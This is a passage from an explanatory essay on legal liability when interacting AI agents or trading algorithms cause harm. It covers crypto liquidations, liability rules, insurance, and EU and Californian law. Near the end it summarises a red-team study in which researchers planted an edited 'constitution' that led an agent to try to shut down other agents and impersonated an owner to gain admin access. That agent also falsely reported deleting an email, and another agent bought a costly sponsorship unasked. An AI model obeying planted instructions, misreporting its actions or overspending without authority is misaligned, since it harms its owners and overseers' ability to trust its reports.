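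Ranking by leverage discourages winning traders from taking large positions on small deposits, but it doesn't restrain losing traders, who can take bigger risks because someone else will cover part of their losses. Chitra proved that no such rule can keep an exchange solvent, protect its future revenue and treat traders fairly at once.

### The liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with new tariffs and crypto prices collapsed. Weiss and Schwartz (2026), in *How a Harvard grad helped make Hyperliquid the biggest new player*, cite data from the analytics site CoinGlass showing that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of traders' leveraged positions that day, the most CoinGlass had ever recorded. Hyperliquid liquidated over $10 billion, Bybit $4.6 billion and Binance $2.4 billion. These figures are the sizes of the positions, and the traders'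 own losses were smaller.

According to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025), the bitcoin orders closest to the market price shrank by more than 90 percent on major exchanges. Forced sales in such a thin market pushed more accounts past their limits, causing more forced sales. Each of the exchanges' programs was enforcing an ordinary deposit requirement.

Hyperliquid publishes enough data for outsiders to reconstruct what it did. In *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues (2026) counted roughly 16 rounds of auto-deleveraging in about twelve minutes, although exchanges had designed it as a last resort to be used once. They estimate that Hyperliquid took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more from winners than it needed to, and that the best alternative rule would have cut the excess to $3 million. Some error is unavoidable because an exchange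 has to choose how much to take before it knows what price the losers' positions will fetch. Binance does not publish comparable records, so its traders can't check its decisions in the same way.

Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, replied to his critics that the forced closures had earned users hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the newsletter writer Tikta. Both claims could be true, because Chitra and his colleagues were measuring how much Hyperliquid needed to take at the time. If the exchange closed a trader's bet on falling prices near the bottom, that trader may have done better than one who still held such a bet when prices recovered.

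Some of the traders who paid had been careful. Market makers often own a coin and bet the same amount that its price will fall, so that their returns don't depend on which way the price moves (Cryptonewz, 2026). If a firm holds $1 million of a coin and the exchange closes its $1 million bet, the next 10 percent fall costs the firm $100,000. The firm can protect itself by selling the coin, but that pushes the price down further.

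Firms that lose a hedge to auto-deleveraging have a reason to trade elsewhere, but the evidence that Hyperliquid's rule drove traders away is weak. By the end of November, the total value of open positions on Hyperliquid was down by nearly half, while Binance had recovered. Several commentators blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive use of auto-deleveraging, but FTI Consulting reported a fall of more than 40 percent from October's highs for the market in general.

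Exchanges accept these drawbacks because they need to act immediately. Many of their users are anonymous and could withdraw their deposits before anyone worked out who should pay. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades in traditional markets, can also reduce winners' gains after a default, but their members are known firms that can settle disputes through the courts.

### What Binance paid back

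Binance voluntarily paid about $283 million to users whose collateral had lost value on its platform. This collateral included USDe, a coin designed to stay at $1, which fell to about $0.65 on Binance but stayed much closer to $1 on other exchanges. Binance valued collateral at its own market's prices, so it liquidated accounts that would have stayed open elsewhere.

Binance denied that this had caused the crash. Its statement, reproduced in Deep News' *Binance* (2025), says that prices in general were lowest between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and that the collateral assets fell severely only after 21:36. If those times are right, the collateral problem did not start the general fall, but it could still have caused the later liquidations that Binance paid for.

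Binance (2025) then offered another $300 million, in payments of $4 to $6,000, and $100 million in loans to institutions. It stressed that it did not take responsibility for market movements. To qualify for a payment, a user had to have lost at least $50, and at least 30 percent of their portfolio, in forced liquidations. Traders whose profitable positions Binance had closed to cover other people's debts probably had no liquidation losses to claim, so they were the least likely to get anything back.

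*Binance's Role In The 10 October 2025 Crypto Crash* (2026), by the law firm Hauzen, suggests that users could claim Binance was negligent in designing its platform or in failing to fix known weaknesses in how it valued collateral. Binance's terms would require them to bring these claims in arbitration. Protos' *Lawsuits are piling up against Binance over Oct. 10* (2026) reported that new lawsuits and arbitrations appeared to be under way, but did not name a case.

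### When one of three firms can't pay

An exchange can cancel trades and take away profits because it controls the accounts. If agents harm someone outside such a system, a court has to divide the loss among the firms it holds liable.

Suppose three firms' agents together cause a $12 million loss, and a court assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to firm A, 25 percent to B and 15 percent to C. A is insolvent and can pay nothing.

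| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $0 | $7.5 million | $4.5 million | $0 |
| Proportionate liability | $0 | $3 million | $1.8 million | $7.2 million |

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all $12 million from C alone. A is insolvent, so if B and C split A's share in proportion to their own, C can then recover $7.5 million from B. If B is insolvent too, C bears the whole loss despite having only 15 percent of the responsibility. Under proportionate liability, each firm owes only its own share, and the victim bears the risk that a firm can't pay. Some American states compromise by holding a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share is above a threshold, such as half. That rule would not help the victim here, because A is the only firm whose share is above half.

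Britain briefly applied proportionate liability to asbestos claims. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that an employer liable under the *Fairchild* exception owed only its own share of the damages. Many former employers no longer existed, so sick workers could have lost much of their compensation. Parliament restored joint and several liability for mesothelioma within three months. Legislators have been less protective of people who lose only money. Australian states, for example, generally apply proportionate liability to such claims.

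Proportionate liability also makes a case harder to prove, because the court must set each firm's share of the loss before the victim can collect. Those shares can vary widely with the formula and with small changes in the assumed facts. Under joint and several liability, the firms can dispute their shares among themselves after the victim has been compensated.

Under joint and several liability, a firm that might have to pay for others has a reason to check whose agents its own will deal with, and to ask for proof that their owners are insured. It may also refuse to deal with small newcomers. Proportionate liability encourages owners to evade payment by putting each agent into a separate company with almost no money. Neither rule helps if every firm took reasonable care and the law requires fault, because there is no liability to divide.

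### Strict liability for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It can do this by assigning the loss to whichever party can prevent the accident most cheaply, whether or not that party was careless.

Suppose interactions between ten firms' agents on a shared platform cost customers an average of $5 million a year. The platform could prevent this with an automatic pause that costs $1 million a year. The firms could also prevent it by testing their agents against one another, at $300,000 each, or $3 million in total. If the platform is strictly liable, it will spend $1 million on the pause to avoid paying $5 million. If the pause cost $6 million and the tests $7 million in total, the platform would compensate the customers instead.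 Calabresi would accept that outcome, since prevention would cost more than the harm.

Under negligence law, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has no reason to run fewer agents. Strict liability gives it one, because the firm pays for the harm that extra agents cause. This makes strict liability considerably better when the number of agents adds to the danger.

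Calabresi's test, which places a loss on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, doesn't require proof of carelessness. It does require knowing what prevention would have cost each party, which may be unclear for a harm nobody has seen before. In the textbook case, either bookseller could have added a price ceiling for almost nothing, so the test would not determine which of them should bear the loss. Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that in cases of doubt the cost should fall on the party best placed to arrange a cheaper solution with the others. This would often be the platform, which already has a contract with every firm.

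A simpler approach is to charge whoever benefits. Employers pay for their delivery drivers' careless driving partly because they profit from the deliveries, and an agent's operator could be treated the same way. But when several operators' agents interact, every operator expected to profit, so this approach doesn't identify which of them should pay.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a small dispute from Australia in which a man's AI agent allegedly got him into a full fitness class by hacking the booking system and removing another customer. The man benefited but could probably have done little to prevent the hacking. The booking company could have secured its system, and the agent's developer could have trained or restricted the agent better. The legal scholar Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility,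 though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, said courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current American law if they see AI as socially useful.

### Treating linked providers as one unit

In 2019 the EU's Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies proposed making companies jointly and severally liable when they cooperate to supply parts of a "commercial and technological unit." The victim would have to show that at least one part had caused the damage in a way that triggers liability, but not which one. Out-Law lists the factors that would identify such a unit: whether the companies market the parts together, how much the parts depend on one another technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is.

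Suppose a warehouse robot injures a worker. One company built the robot, another wrote its navigation software and a third runs the cloud service that directs it. They sell the three as a package. If the logs do not show which part failed, the worker could claim the full loss from any of the companies. This would give the companies good reason to keep better logs and agree in advance on how to share the cost.

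The proposal would probably not have applied to the flash crash. The mutual fund group and the high-frequency traders marketed nothing together, and any trader could deal with any other. It also would not help a victim if every part of a package worked properly, because the victim must still show that one of the parts triggers liability.

### A fund for interconnected systems

The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner (2021), in *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence*, would make an operator answer for an autonomous agent much as an employer answers for an employee. If people and AI work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise would pay. If harm comes from interconnected systems, which they call crowds, and nobody can trace it to particular agents, a collective fund would pay. The law would define which companies belong to the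 pool, and a public body would run it. Members would contribute partly in advance and partly after a loss, and the fund could try to recover money from those responsible. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, also propose a fund because they think existing liability law cannot always assign responsibility.

To claim from a compensation fund, a victim would have to prove the loss and its connection to the kind of system the fund covers, but would not have to identify who was at fault. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau already works in a similar way. It compensates people injured by untraced drivers, and motor insurers pay for it through a levy.

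A national compensation fund is poorly suited to trading losses. When Ann sold her shares for $23,600 less than they were worth, her buyer gained $23,600. A fund that repaid Ann and let her buyer keep the gain would pay traders as a group for a loss they had not suffered. Such a fund suits blackouts better, because spoiled food and lost working hours make nobody richer. Collecting from foreign operators whose agents caused part of the harm would also be difficult for a national fund.

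### Does pooling make firms careless?

The usual objection to a fund is that its members have less reason to be careful. Suppose 100 firms share losses that average $20 million a year, so each contributes $200,000. One of them could spend $30,000 on better limits for its agent and reduce the expected losses by $100,000. The firms together would be $70,000 better off, but that firm's contribution would fall by only $1,000, so it would probably not spend the money.

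Supporters of pooling can reply that contributions need not be equal. If the fund lowers the firm's contribution by the full $100,000, the firm will spend the $30,000. The fund has to estimate how much risk each member adds, which is close to the problem of dividing responsibility after an accident. But the estimate can be rougher, because an error of a few thousand dollars in an annual contribution is much easier to tolerate than an error in a single judgment for the whole loss. A fund could charge more for agents that place many orders, lack hard limits or use the same model as many others, and it could correct its charges as claims came in.

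Members can also watch one another. In the United States, each nuclear reactor's operator carries its own insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an organization that inspects its members' plants. Trading firms would find it harder to inspect one another because their algorithms are secret.

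### What insurers did about AI agents

Governments could instead require every operator to buy insurance, as they require drivers to. Ordinary liability insurance pays only if the policyholder is legally liable, so it would not help by itself when nobody is at fault. Britain dealt with this for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim and can then try to recover the money from anyone else who is liable.

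In spring 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover through Armilla, a startup, for legal claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. In July, another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched with a plan to combine insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This is a private way to tie contributions to risk, but an audit of one agent may reveal little about how it will interact with others. An agent could also contribute to an emergent harm while performing exactly as it did in testing, without triggering a policy against underperformance.

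Other insurers tried to limit their exposure. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, including those from agents, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI became available in the standard policy wording that Verisk supplies to many American insurers. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose agent had gone wrong, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

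His concern applies to agents that share a model or react to one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the cost will rarely exceed $20 million. If the agents all fail together, once in a hundred years on average, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in the year they fail. A compulsory fund could borrow that sum and collect it from its members afterward, at $100,000 a year each for ten years before interest. A private insurer could not count on collecting the money afterward, because its customers could leave.

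## What the law and new proposals require for populations of AI agents

The trading programs of 2010 traded on a few exchanges that could identify their members, recorded every order and could halt all trading at once. AI agents built on language models may interact without any such central venue. In the middle of a task, one company's agent can find another company's agent, give it instructions in plain English and never deal with it again. Each agent can also change its behavior based on what the other wrote.

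In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by who governs them. A company that runs every agent itself can change any of them. On a shared platform, several companies agree to common rules, and none can alter another's agent. The open internet has no central authority, so nobody could order a pause like CME's five-second one, and a company that wants a safeguard may have to persuade strangers to adopt it.

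### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of six AI agents. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with a memory, an email account and access to a chat server, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also send it requests.

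A researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux told the two agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. In that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

Each message produced one reply, so the conversation could not end on its own, but it did not grow either. With three agents under the same instruction, each message would have drawn two replies. The number of messages would have doubled every round, so a single message would have led to 1,024 replies in the tenth round. The booksellers' programs had the same weakness, because their formulas also lacked a stopping point.

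A person set up the nine-day loop on purpose, and it cost very little. In an earlier false alarm, two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange. Their owner panicked and shut Flux down, but someone had been prompting the agents every few messages.

Unsafe behavior also spread from one agent to another. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" and store a link to it in its memory, then edited the document to add holidays with special instructions. On one holiday, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Caution could spread too, as when an agent called Doug warned another, Mira, that a researcher's requests to move files looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to stop complying.

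The study is good evidence that one agent can pass on instructions or habits to another, but weak evidence about how often this causes harm, because the researchers were looking for examples of failure and did not try to measure a rate. People started most of the agents' actions, the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run, and none of the agents worked for competing firms. Shapira and her colleagues ask who should be responsible when agents trigger one another's actions, but do not answer the question.

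### Three companies and a burst pipe

Suppose Nora leaves her mountain cottage empty for the winter. She subscribes to a home assistant from company X and tells it to keep the cottage safe and cheap to run. X's agent hires two other agents from an online directory. Company Y's agent turns the heating down when electricity is expensive, but never lets the living room fall below 8°C. Company Z's agent opens the attic vents whenever indoor relative humidity passes 70 percent.

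Cooling the air in a house raises its relative humidity. On a freezing night Y's agent turns the heating down, the humidity passes 70 percent, and Z's agent opens the vents. A pipe in the attic freezes and bursts, causing $40,000 of damage.

All three agents did what their makers had specified. If the heating had been at its usual level, the vents would have stayed shut. If the vents had stayed shut, the attic would have stayed above freezing. Y's and Z's agents were therefore both but-for causes of the harm, and so was X's, which brought them together. Nora can easily prove factual causation if she can find out what happened, but it is harder for her to show that one of the companies did something wrong.

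### California's AI defense rule and American tort law

If the cottage is in California, she can start with Civil Code section 1714.46, passed as Assembly Bill 316 and in effect since 1 January 2026. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. X therefore can't escape liability by arguing that nobody at X chose Y's or Z's agent.

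Anita Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, objects that the law does not specify which company loses this defense when systems from several companies interact. As the law is worded, all three companies seem to lose it, because each developed an AI system that Nora would accuse of causing the damage. The greater difficulty is that losing the defense does not make a company liable. The section lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or entity. X could still argue that it had no reason to expect this combination of agents, or that Y and Z were more to blame.

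Nora would still have to prove negligence. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill cites the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Z seems the most likely to be found negligent. It could have programmed its agent to keep the vents shut in freezing weather, as easily as a bookseller could have capped a price. It could also have foreseen the danger without knowing about Y's agent, because many people turn down the heating when they leave a house empty. X may have been careless in letting its agent give two other agents control of the same building without checking for conflicts. Y has the best defense, since a minimum of 8°C would have protected the pipes if the vents had been shut.

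If a jury found X and Z negligent, Nora could collect the whole repair bill from either one, because California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses.

The rule that an employer pays for an employee's carelessness would be harder to apply. American agency law recognizes only persons as agents and treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Srinivasan adds that the rule requires a principal who authorized the agent's actions, and nobody at X specifically authorized Z's agent. A court might compare Z's agent to an independent contractor, in which case X would usually be liable only if it had selected or supervised the contractor carelessly.

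American strict product liability would also be hard to apply. Mukherjee and Chang note that the leading summary of the law applies it to defective "tangible personal property", which an online agent is not. Another doctrine protects the maker of a sound component from liability for a product that someone else built with it, and would probably protect Y. But Srinivasan points out that this doctrine assumes somebody chose the components in advance. X's agent chose them during the job, so a court would have to decide whether X assembled a product. If the court decided that X didn't, nobody would legally have assembled the combination that flooded the cottage.

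Now suppose the winter is mild and no pipe bursts, but the heating runs harder for weeks because the vents are open, adding $3,000 to Nora's electricity bill. She has lost only money and has no contract with Y or Z, so a negligence claim is unlikely to succeed. Her best claim is against X for breach of contract, but X's terms may rule it out. JPMorgan, for example, makes clients bear losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

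### The EU's new product liability rules

Nora would be better off in the EU if she hired the agents after *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) takes effect. It covers products first supplied or put into use after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness. The directive counts software as a product, and a recital that Lexaris reproduces extends this to software used over the internet and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

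A product is defective if it does not provide the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including connected ones. An agent can therefore be defective even if it does exactly what its maker described. Z's agent is probably defective, since a maker of ventilation controls should expect other devices to control the heating. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. Nora could use this against Z, whose agent was supposed to protect the house from damp, and perhaps against X, if X marketed its assistant as a way to keep a home safe.

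X may also have to pay for a defect in Z's agent. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective component that was connected to its product within the manufacturer's control, which includes connections it authorized or consented to. X built an assistant that hires other agents, so it arguably consented in advance to whatever the assistant hired. X could reply that consent requires knowing which component is involved. The directive's definition of control does not settle this question, which affects any company that sells a coordinating agent.

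If X and Z are both liable, Nora can recover everything from either of them. X can't reduce what it owes her by blaming Y or exclude its liability in its terms, but it can seek a contribution from Z afterward. If Z is outside the EU, Nora can turn to its importer or its authorized representative in the EU. The directory where X's agent found Z might be liable as an online platform if it failed to identify any such company within a month of her request. This applies only if the directory lets consumers buy from traders and meets further conditions in EU law.

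Nora must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and Nora shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

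Manufacturers also have a defense if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defense. Z could hardly use it, because an engineer could have found the problem with a thermometer. It would be more useful to a company whose agent behaved dangerously only in a large group of other agents that nobody knew how to simulate.

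The directive excludes many of the losses that interacting agents usually cause. It compensates individuals for injury, property damage and loss of personal data, and for the costs that follow from these. It does not cover Nora's electricity bill, an investor's losses in a market crash or the higher price a customer pays because two pricing agents stopped competing. If Nora used the cottage only as a rental business, the damage from the burst pipe would be excluded too. She could not sue Z under the directive if its agent were free, open-source software that Z supplied outside any commercial activity. An agent first sold in 2025 stays under the old directive, so courts may have to decide when an upgrade is big enough to make it a new product.

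| | X (coordinator) | Y (heating) | Z (ventilation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe, California negligence law | Possibly, if it should have checked for conflicts | Probably not | Probably |
| Burst pipe, EU product liability | Probably, if its own agent was unsafe or it consented to the connection | Probably not | Probably |
| Higher electricity bill | Only if its contract with Nora allows a claim | Probably not | Probably not |

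### The liability directive that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

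The withdrawal matters most for losses that the product directive excludes, because national negligence rules can cover some of those. It matters less for emergent harm than its critics sometimes imply, because the presumption would have applied only after Nora had shown that someone was at fault. It would not have helped her against an operator that had taken reasonable care.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wants the rules to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member, answered that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. The same month, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian Socialist member Brando Benifei about the difficulty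 of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies that build and use an AI system. Responsibility for an exploding phone charger is easier to assign, because the charger has one manufacturer and its failure doesn't depend on other chargers.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because it sets duties that regulators enforce and does not compensate victims. Its most demanding duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in the electricity supply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agent that manages the heating in one cottage would probably not be high-risk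 even then.

The Act divides most duties between providers, who develop a system and supply it under their own name, and deployers, who use it under their authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes both definitions. X, Y and Z are each the provider of their own agent. Nora is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. X might be a deployer of Y's and Z's agents, but it is odd to say a company uses a system under its authority when it has never heard of that system. Deployers of high-risk systems must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system, but if X's agent hires another agent for twenty minutes, nobody at X will have read the instructions for that agent.

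The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. Its definition of a serious incident is also broad enough to cover many emergent harms, because it includes an incident that leads "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not require a malfunction.

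But the duty to report depends on a provider linking the incident to its own system. Suppose the agents had managed heating for a whole city and X, Y and Z were all providers of high-risk systems. Z's records would show vents opening at the correct humidity, and Y's would show the temperature staying above the minimum. Each provider might sincerely conclude that it had nothing to report. The Act would work better for emergent harm if providers had to report serious incidents near their systems even when they doubted the connection, because a regulator could then combine partial reports from all three.

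Providers of high-risk systems will also have to keep monitoring them after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring. The Commission could use that guidance to ask providers to record which other agents their own have interacted with.

The delay may also make victims' claims harder to prove. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Until the high-risk duties apply, victims will have fewer such requirements to rely on.

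### Logs at each handover

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record every time one agent hands work to another. The record would identify the agent, its developer, the instructions it received and the output it produced. Much of the technology for this exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published a common way to record agents' actions and their use of tools, and Google and Anthropic have each released a protocol that lets agents connect to other companies' systems. No law requires companies to use this technology to keep such records.

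A logging duty would fill a gap in the EU's disclosure rules, which cover only evidence that the defendant has. A company that never recorded its agent's messages has none to disclose, so companies may prefer not to keep records unless the law requires them to.

In Nora's case, the log would contain X's instructions to Y's agent and Z's agent, but no messages between the two, because they affected each other only through the air in her house, as trading programs affect one another through prices. The log would still help her by showing that X told neither agent about the other. To reconstruct what happened that night, her expert would also need the temperature and humidity readings and a record of when the vents opened.

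The record also has to come from the system, not from the agent's own summary. When a researcher in the laboratory study asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, Ash reset its email program and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still on the mail server. An investigator would have needed a log of Ash's commands to see what it had done, because its report was wrong. Even with a complete log, the cause of a failure could still be disputed, since current methods for finding the decisive error often pick the wrong step.

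### Verifiable identities

Srinivasan proposes that every agent in a chain should have an identity that investigators can trace to its developer, because a log is of little use if nobody can tell who was behind each agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity and authorization a priority. Srinivasan reports that NIST has also published a concept paper on adapting existing identity standards to systems of agents. Courts and regulators may later treat the initiative's standards as evidence of what a careful company does, although the initiative itself does not make anyone liable.

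Shapira and her colleagues found that agents do badly without reliable identities. A researcher changed his display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the original chat channel, Ash checked his permanent user number and refused his requests. When he opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash accepted him as its owner. At his request, it deleted the files that stored its memory and gave him administrative access. An identity that worked in every channel would have prevented Ash from mistaking him for its owner.

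An identity certificate would not have stopped the false constitution. It would have correctly identified Ash as the agent trying to shut down other agents, but the instructions had come from an outsider through a document that Ash trusted. An investigator would need to know the source of the instructions as well as the agent's identity.

An agent's identity should also include the name of its operator, who may have no connection to the developer. If a thousand shops run copies of one company's pricing agent, a customer cannot tell from the developer's name which shop raised the price.

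### Making the coordinator pay first

Srinivasan also suggests that lawmakers choose a rule for dividing liability between developers whose agents combined without human authorization. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless that developer proves otherwise. Under this rule, Nora would claim from X without having to find out which agents X's agent had hired.

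The practical case for this rule is that X is well placed to arrange the cheapest precautions, much as Calabresi and Melamed wanted. X designed the assistant to hire other agents, has a contract with Nora, and can require insurance or test results from the companies it deals with. It could also limit its assistant to agents it had tested together, which would make the combination a deliberate choice again.

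The easiest way for X to avoid unfamiliar agents is to use only its own, so a strong presumption could favor large companies that build everything themselves. Letting X rebut the presumption by showing it had checked for conflicts would reduce this effect, but it would also bring back some of the arguments about reasonable care that the presumption was meant to avoid.

Many emergent harms also have no coordinator. The two booksellers' programs interacted only because both were selling the same book. The person who set Ash and Flux talking owned neither of them. Even where X is the coordinator, Z's agent might hire a fourth agent, making Z a coordinator too. A rule would have to specify whether responsibility stays with X or moves down the chain.

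### Liability that depends on who planned the task

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would choose the legal rule based on how the person and the agent worked together. If the person controls each step, the agent is a tool, and ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply. If they plan together, courts would borrow from the law on contractors and professional advice. If the agent changes its own goals without checking with anyone, Yao compares it to an employee who wanders off the job and would also apply strict product liability.

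One of Yao's examples comes from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he finally paid nearly €4,000 to attend. For Yao, the case depends on whether buying a sponsorship was part of a plan they shared or a means the agent chose without asking for his approval.

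This approach gives courts a sensible question to ask in a case like Heyneman's, and they should usually be able to answer it from the conversation log. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require developers to build in such checks and keep such logs. The categories are less helpful when no agent departs from the authorized plan. Nora asked X's assistant to keep the cottage safe and cheap, and it reasonably hired one agent for heating and another for damp. Each agent stayed within its job, so a court would find no departure from the plan. The danger came from the combination of two authorized actions.

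Yao's standard could still apply to X if the standard required a coordinating agent to check that the tasks it assigned were compatible. The flash crash investigators would have needed a duty like this, which covers how actions combine, but they had none.

### Treating a group of agents like a company

Another approach is to treat the group as one actor instead of looking for the agent at fault. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind point out that AI agents could form groups that, like corporations, can do things no member could do alone. In their example, one agent coordinates a financial report that none of the agents could produce alone, while others find the documents, extract the figures and analyze the trends. They use the comparison with corporations to argue that testing each agent separately will miss what the group can do.

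Comparing a group of agents to a company is attractive for emergent harm because courts can hold a company liable without deciding which employee made the mistake. Courts can do this because a company has a registered name, its own money and directors who can be made to answer questions. The three agents in Nora's cottage shared none of these. They formed a group for one winter, and none of their makers knew it existed. Before the law could treat the group as a company, someone would have to decide who belonged to it and who had to provide the money.

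Requiring groups of agents to register, name a responsible firm and carry insurance would be more realistic for groups that last than for short-lived ones. Tomašev and his colleagues suggest watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A regulator could use a similar sign to decide when the requirements apply to a cluster. Agents could avoid them by changing partners often, so the rule would need to cover clusters that re-form with different members.

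Their own proposal focuses on where agents meet, and would have them trade in controlled markets separate from the open internet and the real financial system. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and a person would check their actions before those actions affected the outside world. In effect, this would give a population of AI agents the system operator it lacks. The operator could keep records and impose pauses, as an exchange does, and could be held to account for bad rules. However, much of the commercial appeal of agents is that they can act on the open internet without such checks, so companies are unlikely to confine them voluntarily.

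### Making the agent itself liable

Nobody can sue an AI system under current American law, and Mukherjee and Chang report that Idaho and Utah have passed laws against giving AI legal personhood. Supporters of personhood sometimes compare an AI agent to a company, which is an artificial person that can own money and be sued.

Mukherjee and Chang discuss an older comparison, between AI agents and enslaved people in Roman law. An enslaved person had no legal personality, but a master could give him a fund to do business with. Creditors could sue the master for up to the value of the fund, or for the whole debt if the master had ordered the deal. A modern version might require each agent to have its own fund. If Z's agent had $10,000, Nora would recover a quarter of her loss. Unless the law set a minimum, Z would have a reason to keep the fund small and the agent busy. But the law could just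 as easily require Z to buy insurance, without creating a new kind of legal person.

Personhood also would not help with the hardest part of an emergent harm, because even if Nora could sue three agents, she would still have to show which of them had done something wrong.

Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood and would use an agent's behavior as evidence about the people behind it. Its goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the care its makers took. They would then map how people and agents influenced one another, so a court could divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. For Z, the missing frost check would be the obvious evidence. The method yields less evidence when every agent had sensible goals and ordinary safety features and the makers had no reason to expect the combination.

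### Waiting for the courts

Lawmakers could reasonably leave all this to existing law. Negligence, contract and joint liability apply to AI agents without changes, and the UK taskforce's statement mostly takes this view for England and Wales. Yao points out that tort law has long been able to divide liability among several parties. Nora has good claims for her burst pipe in both California and the EU without any law about multi-agent systems. Detailed rules written in 2026 for coordinators and hired specialists might also not fit how companies organize their agents two years later. It is hard to judge how well the EU's rules work because its new product liability regime and most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet.

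This argument is strongest for the rules on who pays, because judges can adjust those one case at a time. It is weakest for records and identities, because a judge can penalize a company for a missing log after an accident but can't recreate the log, and nobody can take an operator to court if its agent can't be traced. Companies also need to agree on common formats before their agents interact. If lawmakers do only one thing early, requiring records at each handover would be the most useful, since every other approach depends on them.

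### The person whose name is on the form

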